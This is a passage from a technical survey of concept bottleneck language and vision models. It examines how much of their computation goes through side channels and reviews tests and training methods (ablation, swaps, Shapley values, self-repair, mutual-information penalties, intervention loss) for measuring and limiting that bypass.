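Guide Labs removed the residual from the finished model and found only a small effect on several standard benchmarks. This result is better evidence that the model can make predictions from its concepts than the concept share is. However, most of these benchmarks are multiple choice, and the model's answer can stay the same even if the probabilities of many tokens change.

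Training without a residual reduced performance much more. Madsen and colleagues compared two models of about 1.5 billion parameters, one with the residual and one without. The second model's concept share was 100% by construction. Its prediction loss was higher throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four continuations, its accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the model with the residual. Chance is 25%, so training without the residual removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing.

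The way Steerling stores its unknown concepts may explain part of this loss. To save memory, the model computes their embeddings as the product of two smaller matrices with an inner dimension of 256, so û can vary in at most 256 of the 4,096 directions that h can. In a separate test with the residual present, this compression lowered the concept share from about 90% to 80% but had no effect on accuracy, as expected, because the residual supplies whatever û can no longer express. Without a residual, the compression limits the information available for prediction.

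It could also explain a conflict with the earlier results. Ismail and colleagues trained models of three sizes in each of two families. The models' accuracy curves almost overlapped with those of ordinary models, although the design they describe has no residual. That design gives every unknown concept its own full embedding.

The developers' main argument for the approach is that its overhead doesn't grow with scale. Ismail and colleagues call it a "fixed tax", and the later paper reaches the same conclusion from experiments spanning three orders of magnitude of computation. The module's share of parameters falls from about 89% in a 10-million-parameter network to about 4% in Steerling-8B. Steerling averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Both of those models used more computation than Steerling.

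The later scaling experiments all kept the residual, so they measure the penalty from adding a layer that restricts nothing once training is over. It isn't surprising that this penalty is small. Madsen and colleagues tested the model without a residual at only one size, and they kept the residual partly because they didn't know how the penalty for removing it would grow in larger models.

### Do the concepts cause the prediction?

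The concept module comes after all 32 transformer layers and reads its concepts from the final hidden state, which already determines the probability of every token. A concept such as "team sports" could therefore be active because the model is about to write "football", rather than causing the model to write it. The module would correctly show that the concept added to the score for "football", but not how the earlier layers arrived at that word. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

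A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected that the attributed concepts might have no causal effect on the model's decisions. It raised the concern that the loss matching activations to labels trains the model on the same signal people use to inspect it, which could make the model look interpretable without changing how it works.

If someone deletes a concept's term and leaves everything else fixed, the logit changes by exactly the reported amount, so the objection is wrong in a narrow sense. But the match would be just as exact if the embeddings were random, because any vector can be split into an arbitrary part and a remainder. The match therefore doesn't show whether the model's earlier computation depends on anything like the named concepts, which is the broader worry.

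The makers' best evidence on this point comes from steering, in which they add a concept's embedding to the hidden states to make the model write about that concept. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for how well it read:

| Model and method | Concept | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the main run, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
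| After the main run, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| After the main run, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 |

After the main training run, steering expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did but produced worse text. About a third of the concepts never became active in the module, however strongly the researchers steered. They attributed this to the absence of such additions in training, so during mid-training they added short phases that rewarded the model for activating an injected concept and for using words associated with it. This improved the scores for both concept expression and text quality. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a similar test with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and kept 84% of the original text quality.

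These results are good evidence that people can control the model with its concept embeddings. They are weaker evidence about how it makes ordinary predictions, as are Tamkin and colleagues' edits to codebook entries. The researchers add the embedding inside the transformer, before the concept module, so the change can reach the output through any of the three parts. Mid-training also taught the model to respond to such changes.

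Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes finding the concepts behind a harmful output and suppressing them while the model runs. Steerling's suppression method pushes the hidden state away from a concept and also lowers the logits of the tokens that the concept promotes, regardless of what raised them. It can therefore block unwanted words that come from the residual. This is useful for control, but blocking a word doesn't show that the concept produced it.

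### Keeping concept information out of the side channel

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) accept that most of a language model's prediction will go through a side channel, but try to keep information about the labelled concepts out of it. They added a concept layer and a parallel layer of unlabelled units to Llama 3 8B, an open language model, with both layers feeding into a linear output layer. Unlike Steerling's residual, the unlabelled units don't automatically supply whatever the concept layer misses.

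They were concerned that the output layer would rely on the unlabelled units and ignore the concepts. They therefore trained a linear classifier to detect the concept from the unlabelled units, and at the same time trained those units to make the classifier's answers uniform across the concepts. If this works, when a person sets the "sport" unit by hand, the unlabelled units won't counteract the change by still indicating "business".

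In the test, one concept unit was set to 100 and the others to zero. The model then wrote text without a prompt, and a separate classifier checked whether the text matched the chosen concept.

| Training texts | Number of concepts | Steering success with the extra training | Steering success without it | Detection accuracy with it | Detection accuracy without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
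| Film reviews (SST2) | 2 | 82% | 57% | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 95% | 69% | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| News (AG News) | 4 | 85% | 52% | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 14 | 76% | 21% | 99.2% | 99.3% |

Without the extra training, steering scored 52% with four concepts and 21% with fourteen, both well above chance. Sun and colleagues describe it as close to random, which is fair for the film reviews, where chance is 50%, but not for these two datasets. The extra training helped considerably on all four datasets. It made the text less fluent for film reviews, where perplexity rose from 59 to 116, but had only a small effect on fluency for the other datasets.

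Detection accuracy barely changed, even where steering success more than tripled. A concept layer can therefore detect its concepts almost perfectly in a model whose output hardly depends on them. Steerling detects its known concepts with a score of 96.2% (the probability of ranking a passage that contains a concept above one that doesn't), but this score doesn't measure how much the model's output depends on those concepts.

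The unlabelled units in Sun and colleagues' models must still supply most of the information for predicting the next word. Four news topics can't determine that word, so grammar, facts and the details of the story all have to come through this side channel. The extra training removes only the concept information that a linear classifier can find. Steerling's independence loss has much the same aim, because if the covariance between two parts is zero, no linear formula can predict one from the other better than by guessing its average. In mid-training, Madsen and colleagues extended this penalty to the residual. Both methods can leave concept information in the side channel in a nonlinear form, which the network's final linear layer can't decode but another network might.

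## How can one tell how much of the computation goes around?

A path contains information about the input or the answer if someone could work it out from the path's signal. A classifier trained on that signal can reveal what information the path contains, but not what the network does with it. For example, a path may contain a full copy of the input that later weights multiply by zero. The network uses the information if changing that information alone changes the output, and it needs the path if its output gets worse without it. A network may use a path it doesn't need, because another path can do the same job.

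### Five tests

The weakest test is to check the graph against the cut criterion. This can rule out a bypass, but if one exists, the graph doesn't show how much of the trained network's computation goes through it.

To measure what information a path contains, a researcher can freeze the network and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the answer from the path's signal. To find out what a bypass adds, the researcher can train one probe on the bottleneck's values and another on those values plus the bypass signal, then compare their accuracy. Neither a probe's accuracy nor a gain from adding the bypass shows that the network uses the information. Sun and colleagues' concept layer, for example, detected its concepts almost perfectly even where they had little effect on the output. A probe that finds nothing may have missed information stored in a form it can't decode.

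Ablation removes or replaces the signal on one path. The resulting loss of accuracy shows how much the network depends on that path when the others are intact.

In a swap, the researcher runs the network on inputs A and B, then runs it on A again with one path's signal taken from B. If the output changes to B's answer, the network uses that path to choose its answer. The researcher can also send A's signal through the bottleneck and B's through the bypass to compare how strongly each path affects the output.

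The last test is to intervene on the bottleneck. The strongest version, based on the cut criterion, is to hold all the bottleneck's values fixed and vary the input. This tests every bypass at once, including any the designer has overlooked.

Correcting single concepts is a weaker check, because corrections can work even in a model that relies heavily on its side channel. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) withheld some concepts during training and added a side channel of unlabelled yes-or-no units. In a model that scored hospital patients' risk from their vital signs, corrections worked just as well as in a model trained on all the concepts. On bird photographs, corrections worked less well when they covered only one or two groups of concepts, but they soon caught up as more groups were corrected.

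### What to put in place of the signal

Ablation requires a replacement value. Researchers commonly use zero, the signal's mean, or a resampled value, meaning the signal from a random other input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a learned constant, chosen to keep the output as close as possible to the original:

a* = argmin_a E[ L(M(x, a), M(x)) ]

Here M(x) is the network's normal output, M(x, a) is its output with the path's signal set to a, and L measures the difference.

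Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect the test is meant to measure. It can also "spoof" later layers, either by making them treat the input as a different one or by giving them a value they never received in training.

Suppose a bypass signal s is −1 or +1 equally often, and so is the bottleneck's code c. The table gives the mean squared error that each replacement causes in two networks:

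| Replacement for s | Output is c·s² | Output is s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero, which is also the mean | 1 | 1 |
| Resampled | 0 | 2 |
| Learned constant | 0 | 1 |

In the first network, s² is always 1, so the bypass carries no information about the input to the output. Setting s to zero still destroys the output, because s is never zero in normal use. In the second network, the bypass supplies the whole answer. Replacing s with a constant gives an error of at least 1, while resampling s gives an error of 2 because the sign is wrong half the time.

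The learned constant never causes more damage than another replacement that is independent of the input, because the damage from a random replacement is an average over many constants, and that average can't be lower than the damage from the best one. The learned constant also suits the search for a bypass because it carries no information about the input, but it has to be fitted separately for each task.

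Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". For the median attention head or feed-forward block, replacing the output with the learned constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the damage from the usual methods therefore came from the replacement value rather than missing information.

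The choice of replacement values also affects tests that keep one set of paths and replace everything else. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) applied such tests to a proposed circuit for the same name task. Resampled values gave lower scores than mean values, and one version of the test gave a median score well above 100%, which would mean the circuit did the task better than the whole model.

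### Swaps can open unused pathways

The network really does produce the swapped signal, but that signal may not fit with the others. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with pairs of numbers that always lie within a circle of radius r. Combining the first number of (r, 0) with the second number of (0, r), both allowed pairs, gives (r, r), which is outside the circle. This mismatch is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can activate a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs. The output may then change as expected, but for the wrong reason.

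In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted extra pathways in four language models to test how well researchers could detect such cases. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions had relied on them. The risk was highest for methods that use training to find the direction in activation space that best changes the answer. When Liu and Chen used such a method on a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of the successful swaps got most of their effect from the planted pathways. This range excludes planted pathways that kept every neuron within its normal range, which are harder to detect.

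In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. About 30% did in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, where the search had to avoid the direction that normally carries the answer. The problem seems uncommon in ordinary swaps, although this check can miss pathways whose neurons all stay within range. Swapping a path's entire signal should carry less risk because it involves no search.

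### Two paths that do the same job

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests whether a set of connections is sufficient by replacing everything outside it, and whether it is necessary by keeping only what is outside it. Guo's U-Nets rebuilt images with the middle fixed at zero, which showed that skips can be sufficient, though neither path is necessary when the path through the middle is sufficient too.

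Suppose the correct answer is −1 or +1, and the bottleneck path and the bypass each deliver it. The network outputs the sign of their sum and guesses if the sum is zero. Setting either path to zero leaves accuracy at 100%, but setting both to zero reduces it to 50%. Neither path appears to contribute when ablated alone, though together they account for all 50 points of accuracy above chance.

Unlike ablating the bypass, replacing its signal with one from an input with the opposite answer makes the two paths cancel, and the network performs at chance. The network therefore uses the bypass, even though the ablation shows that it can work without it.

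Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the joint damage between the paths. The researcher removes the paths one at a time in every possible order, records how much extra damage each removal causes, and averages over the orders. In this example, the first removal causes no damage and the second causes 50 points of damage. Each path is removed second in one of the two orders, so its Shapley value is (0 + 50)/2 = 25 points.

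The shares now add up, but they hide how the paths work together. Two other networks give the same shares. In one, each path delivers the answer for a different half of the inputs. In the other, each path delivers a random sign and the answer is their product. These are the losses in percentage points:

| What the paths deliver | Bypass removed | Bottleneck path removed | Both removed | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
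| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same answer | 0 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Answers for different inputs | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Two factors of the answer | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | −50 |

One could say of all three networks that half of the computation goes through the bypass, yet closing it would lower the score by 0, 25 or 50 points, depending on the network. The networks differ in the last column, which shows the joint damage minus the two single damages. The computation needed to calculate Shapley values also grows quickly with the number of paths. Twenty paths have more than a million possible combinations, so in large networks researchers can only sample some of the orders.

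GPT-2 small has redundant paths of this kind. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three attention heads that do most to supply the right name in the task about Mary and John. The right name's logit had been 2.57 higher than the wrong one's, and this margin fell by only 0.28. Eight other heads were already known to act as backups. Removing all eleven together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

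Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every test that examines one component of the intact network at a time. Their method therefore measures each head's effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, and looks for an increase. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. However, the method requires the researcher to know which main heads to remove.

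### When later layers make up for the loss

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct effect, the amount the layer itself adds to the answer's logit, with the total change in that logit.

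The total change was often smaller. A later attention layer contributed more than usual, and later feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses made up for about 70% of the loss. The model had been trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suggested was how networks learn self-repair.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair when single attention heads were removed, in several model families on ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the logit rose after the removal.

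Part of the effect comes from normalization. The final step of a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, S. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, which enlarges everything that remains. If no later block reacts, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

where S′ is the size after the removal. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is then 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalization alone has made up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough guide.

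A backup may not have to switch on. Suppose one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works this way. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they moved the main neurons' signals in steps from their normal values to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer. Most of the later components changed linearly, whereas a backup that switched on would have stayed flat at first and then risen. Of the 81 they tested, 52 opposed the main signal, 16 reinforced it and 13 had no clear response.

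They chose these components for promoting or suppressing words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But layers often oppose each other even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly cancel each other in five of seven model families, though not in GPT-2.

Self-repair can also shrink as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared Pythia models of different sizes on the name task. They removed heads until the direct contribution to the right name's margin had fallen by 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the loss remained. One reason is that the smaller model had heads that normally lowered the margin by about 1.1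 logits and could lower it less after the removal, while such heads in the larger model lowered it by only 0.2.

To stop the network from compensating, they held other heads at their normal outputs during a similar ablation. The values are in logits, and a negative loss means the margin improved:

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss with normal responses | Loss with backups held fixed | Loss with backups and suppressing heads held fixed |
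| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, an ordinary ablation would make the removed heads look useless, but holding the other heads fixed shows nearly all of their contribution. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, however, the loss with the other heads held fixed was twice the contribution removed, because fixing them also affects later layers.

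Removing a bypass can understate how much the network normally uses it, because later layers may compensate for the loss. This can happen when the bypass rejoins the network early, as in a U-Net or a transformer with codebooks, but not in Steerling, where it joins at the final linear layer and no later block can compensate.

### The completeness score

Havasi and colleagues propose a score for how much of the relevant information a set of concepts holds:

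C = I(y;c) / I(y;c,x)

Here y is the correct answer, c the concepts and x the input. The denominator equals I(y;c) + I(y;x|c), where the second term measures what the input adds about y once the concepts are known. The score is therefore 1 if the input adds nothing and 0 if the concepts are irrelevant.

In the earlier example, where the answer is "yes" if at least two of three conditions hold, the answer carries 1 bit. Labels for two of the conditions determine the answer half the time and otherwise give no information about it, so I(y;c) is 0.5 bits. If the input reveals all three conditions, C = 0.5/1 = 0.5.

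Havasi and colleagues estimate the score using a trained model with a side channel z. For the denominator, the model predicts the answer y normally. For the numerator, a small extra network predicts z from the concepts, and the model uses that prediction in place of the actual z. Each term is the entropy of y plus the average log-probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

Debot and Marra object that the score can be 1 even if the predictor ignores the concepts. Suppose the concepts fully determine the answer and the side channel is a single unit that holds it. A linear predictor could use only that unit and give every concept a weight of zero. The extra network can still work out z from the concepts, so the numerator equals the denominator and C = 1, but correcting a concept by hand would not change the answer. The Sidechannel Independence Score would reveal this, because with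 z held constant the model would give every input the same answer.

The exact ratio is defined using only y, c and x, so it is the same for every model trained on the same data and can't measure what any one model uses.

The score is still useful for deciding whether a model needs more concepts or a side channel. It rose towards 1 when Havasi and colleagues added groups of concepts. If the score is low, an accurate model must be getting information from somewhere other than the true concepts. A score of 1 means that the input adds nothing to what the concepts provide, though the concepts may still not determine the answer. On the birds, accuracy from the true concepts kept rising after the score had reached 1, because a concept label can record something the photograph doesn't show, such as the colour of the belly.

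### Measures compared

| Measure | What it detects | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graph inspection | Whether a bypass can exist | The trained network may not use it |
| Probe | Information in a path's signal | The network may ignore it, or the probe may miss it |
| Completeness score | Whether the input adds to the concepts | It can be 1 when the predictor reads only the side channel |
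| Single ablation | Whether the network needs a path while the others work | Unfamiliar values exaggerate the need, and backups hide it |
| Shapley value | A path's average share of the joint damage | Redundant and independent paths can get equal shares |
| Swap | Whether the output follows a path's information | It can activate pathways that real inputs never use |
| Setting one concept | Whether the output responds to that concept | The side channel may still supply much of the answer |
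| Fixing the whole bottleneck | Whether any bypass affects the output | The fixed values may not fit the new input |
| Sidechannel Independence Score | How often predictions stay the same without the side channel | A model that nearly always gives one answer can score well |
| Concept share of logits | The size of the concepts' contributions | Large contributions can cancel |

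## Can a bypass be kept without emptying the bottleneck?

If the labelled concepts leave out something the answer depends on, a network without a bypass either loses accuracy, as the small Steerling model without a residual did, or learns to send the missing information through the concept values. Sending it that way can make the values useless as descriptions. Havasi and colleagues trained a bird classifier without a bypass and gave the concept loss a weight of 0.01. It named the right species for 82.1% of photographs but got all 112 concepts right for only 0.1% of them.

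A side channel removes the need for this leakage, but the network may then stop using its concepts. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to limit the side channel to information the concepts lack.

### A separate place for the missing information

Havasi and colleagues make the case that a side channel can relieve leakage. Their model predicts yes-or-no concepts c and extra unlabelled yes-or-no units z. Training maximizes

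log p(c|x) + log E[p(y|c,z)]

where x is the input, y is the answer, and E averages over the values of z that the network might draw for that input. The second term uses the true concept labels in place of the predicted ones. The network therefore gains nothing by hiding information about the answer in its concept values, and has to put it in z.

The researchers withheld some of the concepts in the hospital and bird tests. The side channel had 20 units in the hospital test and 100 in the bird test, and adding more made no significant difference. These models predicted about as accurately as jointly trained models that could leak information through continuous concept values. When the researchers replaced z with a guess based on the concepts alone, accuracy fell to that of a model with yes-or-no concepts and no side channel.

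Havasi and colleagues conclude that the side channel holds precisely the information that leaks in the other design. Equal accuracy doesn't prove this, but it shows that a network can get the benefit of leakage without distorting its concept values. The side channel raised the time for one pass through the hospital data from 173 to 309 seconds, but it made almost no difference on the bird data, where the image network accounts for most of the computation.

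A side channel doesn't repair every fault in a concept layer. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2024) examines whether each concept's prediction depends only on the relevant part of the image. One test searches for the changes outside that region that most alter the prediction. Another masks the region of an unrelated concept. Many models failed, even on data with no shortcut to exploit.

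Raman and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from leakage, and the training objective above shows why a side channel is unlikely to solve it. The term that trains the concept predictor, log p(c|x), rewards a correct label regardless of where in the image the evidence came from. Adding z lets information about the answer bypass the concepts, but it does not penalize the predictor for recognizing a "red fruit" by the bowl it sits in.

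### Keeping the two paths from overlapping

Even if the concepts are useful, the side channel can carry a second copy of them. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, tested three ways to discourage this. One penalizes covariance between the concepts and the side channel. Another, whitening, transforms all the values so that no two are correlated. Both remove only linear relationships.

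The third method penalizes mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships. A small network q learns to predict the side-channel values z from the concepts c. The penalty is

E[log q(z|c)] for real pairs − E[log q(z|c)] for shuffled pairs

The penalty is zero when q predicts z no better from the image's own concepts than from another image's. If q is accurate, the penalty is an upper bound on the mutual information between z and the concepts.

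CIFAR-100 is a clear test because its 100 classes of photographs form 20 groups of five, which Zabounidis and colleagues used as concepts. Guessing the class from the group alone gives 20% accuracy, so the side channel has to supply the log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits that identify the class within its group. Without a penalty, nothing prevents the side channel from carrying all log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits and making the concepts redundant.

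The researchers measured accuracy normally, with the true concepts, with concepts taken from a random other image, and with random side-channel values:

| Model | Normal | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random side channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No side channel | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| Side channel, no penalty | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| Covariance penalty | 60% | 73% | 59% | 2% |
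| Mutual-information penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |

Without a penalty, giving the model the wrong concepts lowered its accuracy by only one percentage point, so it hardly depended on them. The covariance penalty did not change this result. With the mutual-information penalty, the wrong concepts lowered accuracy to 8%. A random image belongs to the right group one time in 20, so a model that depended completely on its concepts would score about 4% when given the wrong ones.

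The model without a penalty still improved by 12 points when it received the true concepts, probably because the side channel often narrows the choice to a few classes. The true group then favours the right one, while a random group usually favours classes already ruled out. On the bird photographs, corrections alone could not distinguish whitening from the mutual-information penalty, because both gave 96% accuracy with the true concepts. With another image's concepts, accuracy was 60% for whitening and 19% for the penalty.

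The penalty reduced normal accuracy on the other datasets, from 79% to 76% on the birds and from 72% to 67% on knee X-rays. With the noisier bird labels that workers gave to individual photographs, the penalty lowered accuracy from 76% to 73% without making corrections more useful, so forcing a network to depend on its concepts helps only if the concepts are reliable.

A later paper by the same group, *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* (2026), calls the duplication "concept-residual overlap" and reports it in standard models across five datasets. In its experiments, the mutual-information penalty restored the models' reliance on the concepts without reducing predictive performance.

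### Fitting the side channel to what is left over

The order of training can also limit overlap. Yuksekgonul and colleagues froze the concept predictor before fitting the side channel to its remaining error. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adds directions that capture missing information, then tries to match them to new concepts that people can name.

The paper's supplement gives an example with two concepts, "black" and "furry", that together distinguish polar bears, brown bears, computers and air conditioners. If the list contained only "black", the model could not distinguish a dark bear from a dark computer. A new direction that separated them would match "furry", which someone could then add to the list. This moves information from the side channel into the concept layer, but only if someone can find a good name for the new direction.

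A simple example shows why the order of training matters. Suppose the answer is c + u, where the concept c and an unlabelled factor u are independent. If both paths train together, the concept layer can contribute wc and the side channel (1 − w)c + u. The error is zero for any w, including w = 0, where the concept layer contributes nothing. If the model fits the true concept first, w is 1 and the side channel has only u left to fit.

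Mistakes in the concept predictor complicate this. When it outputs ĉ instead of c, the remaining error is u + (c − ĉ). If the side channel reads the input more accurately than the concept predictor does, it can learn to supply both terms. For example, when c is 1 and ĉ is 0, the side channel adds the missing 1 and the answer is right. If a person then corrects ĉ to 1, the side channel still adds 1 and the answer becomes wrong. Fitting the side channel to the error left by the true concepts avoids this problem, because that error is only u.

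### Training on corrected concepts

A more general version of this remedy adds an intervention loss, which is the average task loss after someone has replaced every predicted concept with its true value:

total loss = task loss + λ₁ · concept loss + λ₂ · intervention loss

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the intervention loss on bird photographs, using only 22 of the 112 concepts and a side channel of 500 units. Correcting the concepts had almost no effect on accuracy in the model trained without the loss, but raised it substantially in the model trained with it. Before any corrections, this second model identified the species in 73.3% of photographs, compared with 47.6% for a concept bottleneck model without a side channel. These two models predicted the concepts about equally well.

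He also compared the five largest weights for each species. With the intervention loss, an average of 4.3 of the five matched those of the model without a side channel, about the same overlap as between two training runs of that model. Without the intervention loss, only 2.0 matched. This overlap suggests that the two models use the concepts similarly, but it doesn't measure how much of each prediction comes from the side channel.

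The intervention loss rewards a model for predicting correctly when its concepts are correct, but it doesn't stop the side channel from encoding the concepts too. Zabounidis and colleagues trained their final predictors on true concepts throughout, and the model without a penalty still scored 59% when given wrong ones. A designer who wants the prediction to depend on the concepts therefore also needs something like the mutual-information penalty or Debot and Marra's penalty on side-channel use.

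### Updating the side channel with the concepts

In most designs, correcting a concept leaves the side channel as it was. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* instead links the two. For each input, the network predicts a joint normal distribution over the scores of the concepts and the side-channel units, including how they vary together. When a person corrects the concepts, the average scores of the side-channel units change to

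μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c)

Here μ_r and μ_c are the original averages of the side channel and the concepts, z_c holds the corrected concept scores, Σ_cc is the covariance among the concepts, and Σ_rc is the covariance between the side channel and the concepts.

Suppose a model has one concept and one side-channel unit. The concept's score has an average of −1 and a variance of 1, and its covariance with the side-channel unit is 0.5. A correction that sets the concept's score to 2 puts it 3 above its average, so the side-channel unit's average rises by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If that average was −1, it becomes 0.5, and the corresponding probability that the unit is on rises from 27% to 62%. If the covariance were zero, the correction wouldn't change the side-channel unit.

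The researchers trained models on reduced sets of concepts for birds and for AwA2, a collection of animal photographs in 50 classes. Their side channel had 20 units. These are the accuracies before any corrections:

| Model | Birds, 22 of 112 concepts | Animals, 9 of 85 concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes-or-no concepts, no side channel | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Linked concepts, no side channel | 49.0% | 68.4% |
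| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Linked concepts and side channel | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

On the animals, the side channel raised accuracy from about 68% to 92%, but so did concept embeddings, which have no such link. The improvement therefore comes from the extra information, which any side channel can carry. On the birds, the linked model did somewhat better than the alternatives, and correcting all its concepts raised its accuracy to above 90%. A linear classifier given only the true concepts could not reach that accuracy, so the model was combining the concepts with information from the side channel.

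A harder test on the bird data used 500 side-channel units. Without the intervention loss, correcting concepts barely changed accuracy, even though a link let each correction update the side channel. With the loss, corrections helped about as much as they did with 20 units. The link alone evidently didn't preserve the effect of corrections, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga's model preserved it with the intervention loss and no link. The published comparisons don't include a version with the loss and a frozen side channel, so they don't show how much the link adds.

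The link also has drawbacks. The number of covariances grows with the square of the number of variables. With 22 concepts, increasing the side channel from 20 units to 500 raises the number of distinct pairs from 861 to 135,981. Updates can also be wrong. On the animal data, correcting the first few concepts slightly worsened the model's concept predictions overall before further corrections improved them.

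### The argument for benign leakage

These methods reflect different views on how much extra information a concept model should carry. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) treat leakage as a fault to measure and reduce. They propose separate scores for unintended information about the answer and about other concepts, and find that these scores predict how models behave when people correct them.

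Espinosa Zarlenga also counts information in a side channel as leakage, but argues that some leakage is necessary. Labelled concepts are usually incomplete, so a model restricted to them will often be too inaccurate to use. If corrections still work when the extra information is included, he sees little reason to prefer the less accurate model, since both models only partly explain what determines the right answer.

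He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the side channel Z holds everything the input X can add to the true concepts C about the answer Y:

I(Y;Z|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

The second, localization, is that the part of the model a person changes when correcting a concept holds that concept's own contribution to the answer. For a single concept with predicted value Ĉ, this means

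I(Y;Ĉ|Z) ≈ I(Y;C)

The intervention loss encourages sufficiency. If the final predictor is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach after full correction is the uncertainty that remains about the answer:

H(Y|C,Z) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;Z|C)

H(Y|C) depends only on the data, so minimizing the loss means maximizing I(Y;Z|C). The proof assumes that a correction replaces the concept values and leaves the rest of the code intact.

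Localization has no such proof. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it arises because using a corrected concept where it already appears is simpler than learning to encode it again elsewhere. As evidence, he trained an ordinary network with the intervention loss but no concept loss, replacing 22 of its units with true concept values whenever he computed the intervention loss. The units still came to reflect the concepts. On average, a unit's value was higher for an image with its concept than for one without it 81% of the time.

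His argument depends on accuracy mattering more than a complete explanation. That priority is reasonable for a tool that gives advice, but less so where someone must check the reasons for each decision. His comparison also leaves out an advantage of a model without a side channel. If its concepts don't leak, a person who sees them knows everything the final predictor received, even when the prediction is wrong. He also sets aside the concern that a model may learn accidental patterns that fail on unfamiliar data, on the grounds that this affects neural networks in general.

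### How a correct concept can worsen a prediction

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, prove that the two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections. Their construction has one labelled concept C and one unlabelled condition U. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The answer is

Y = C + bU

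where b can be any number above 1. With b = 10, the labelled concept adds 1 to the answer and the unlabelled condition adds 10.

The concept predictor outputs Ĉ, which is wrong in a small share of cases. Let that share be 1%. The side channel has one unit, which records whether the predicted concept and the unlabelled condition differ:

Z = Ĉ ⊕ U

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive-or. The final predictor recovers U by comparing the concept with the side channel, then adds the two contributions:

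prediction = concept + 10 · (concept ⊕ Z)

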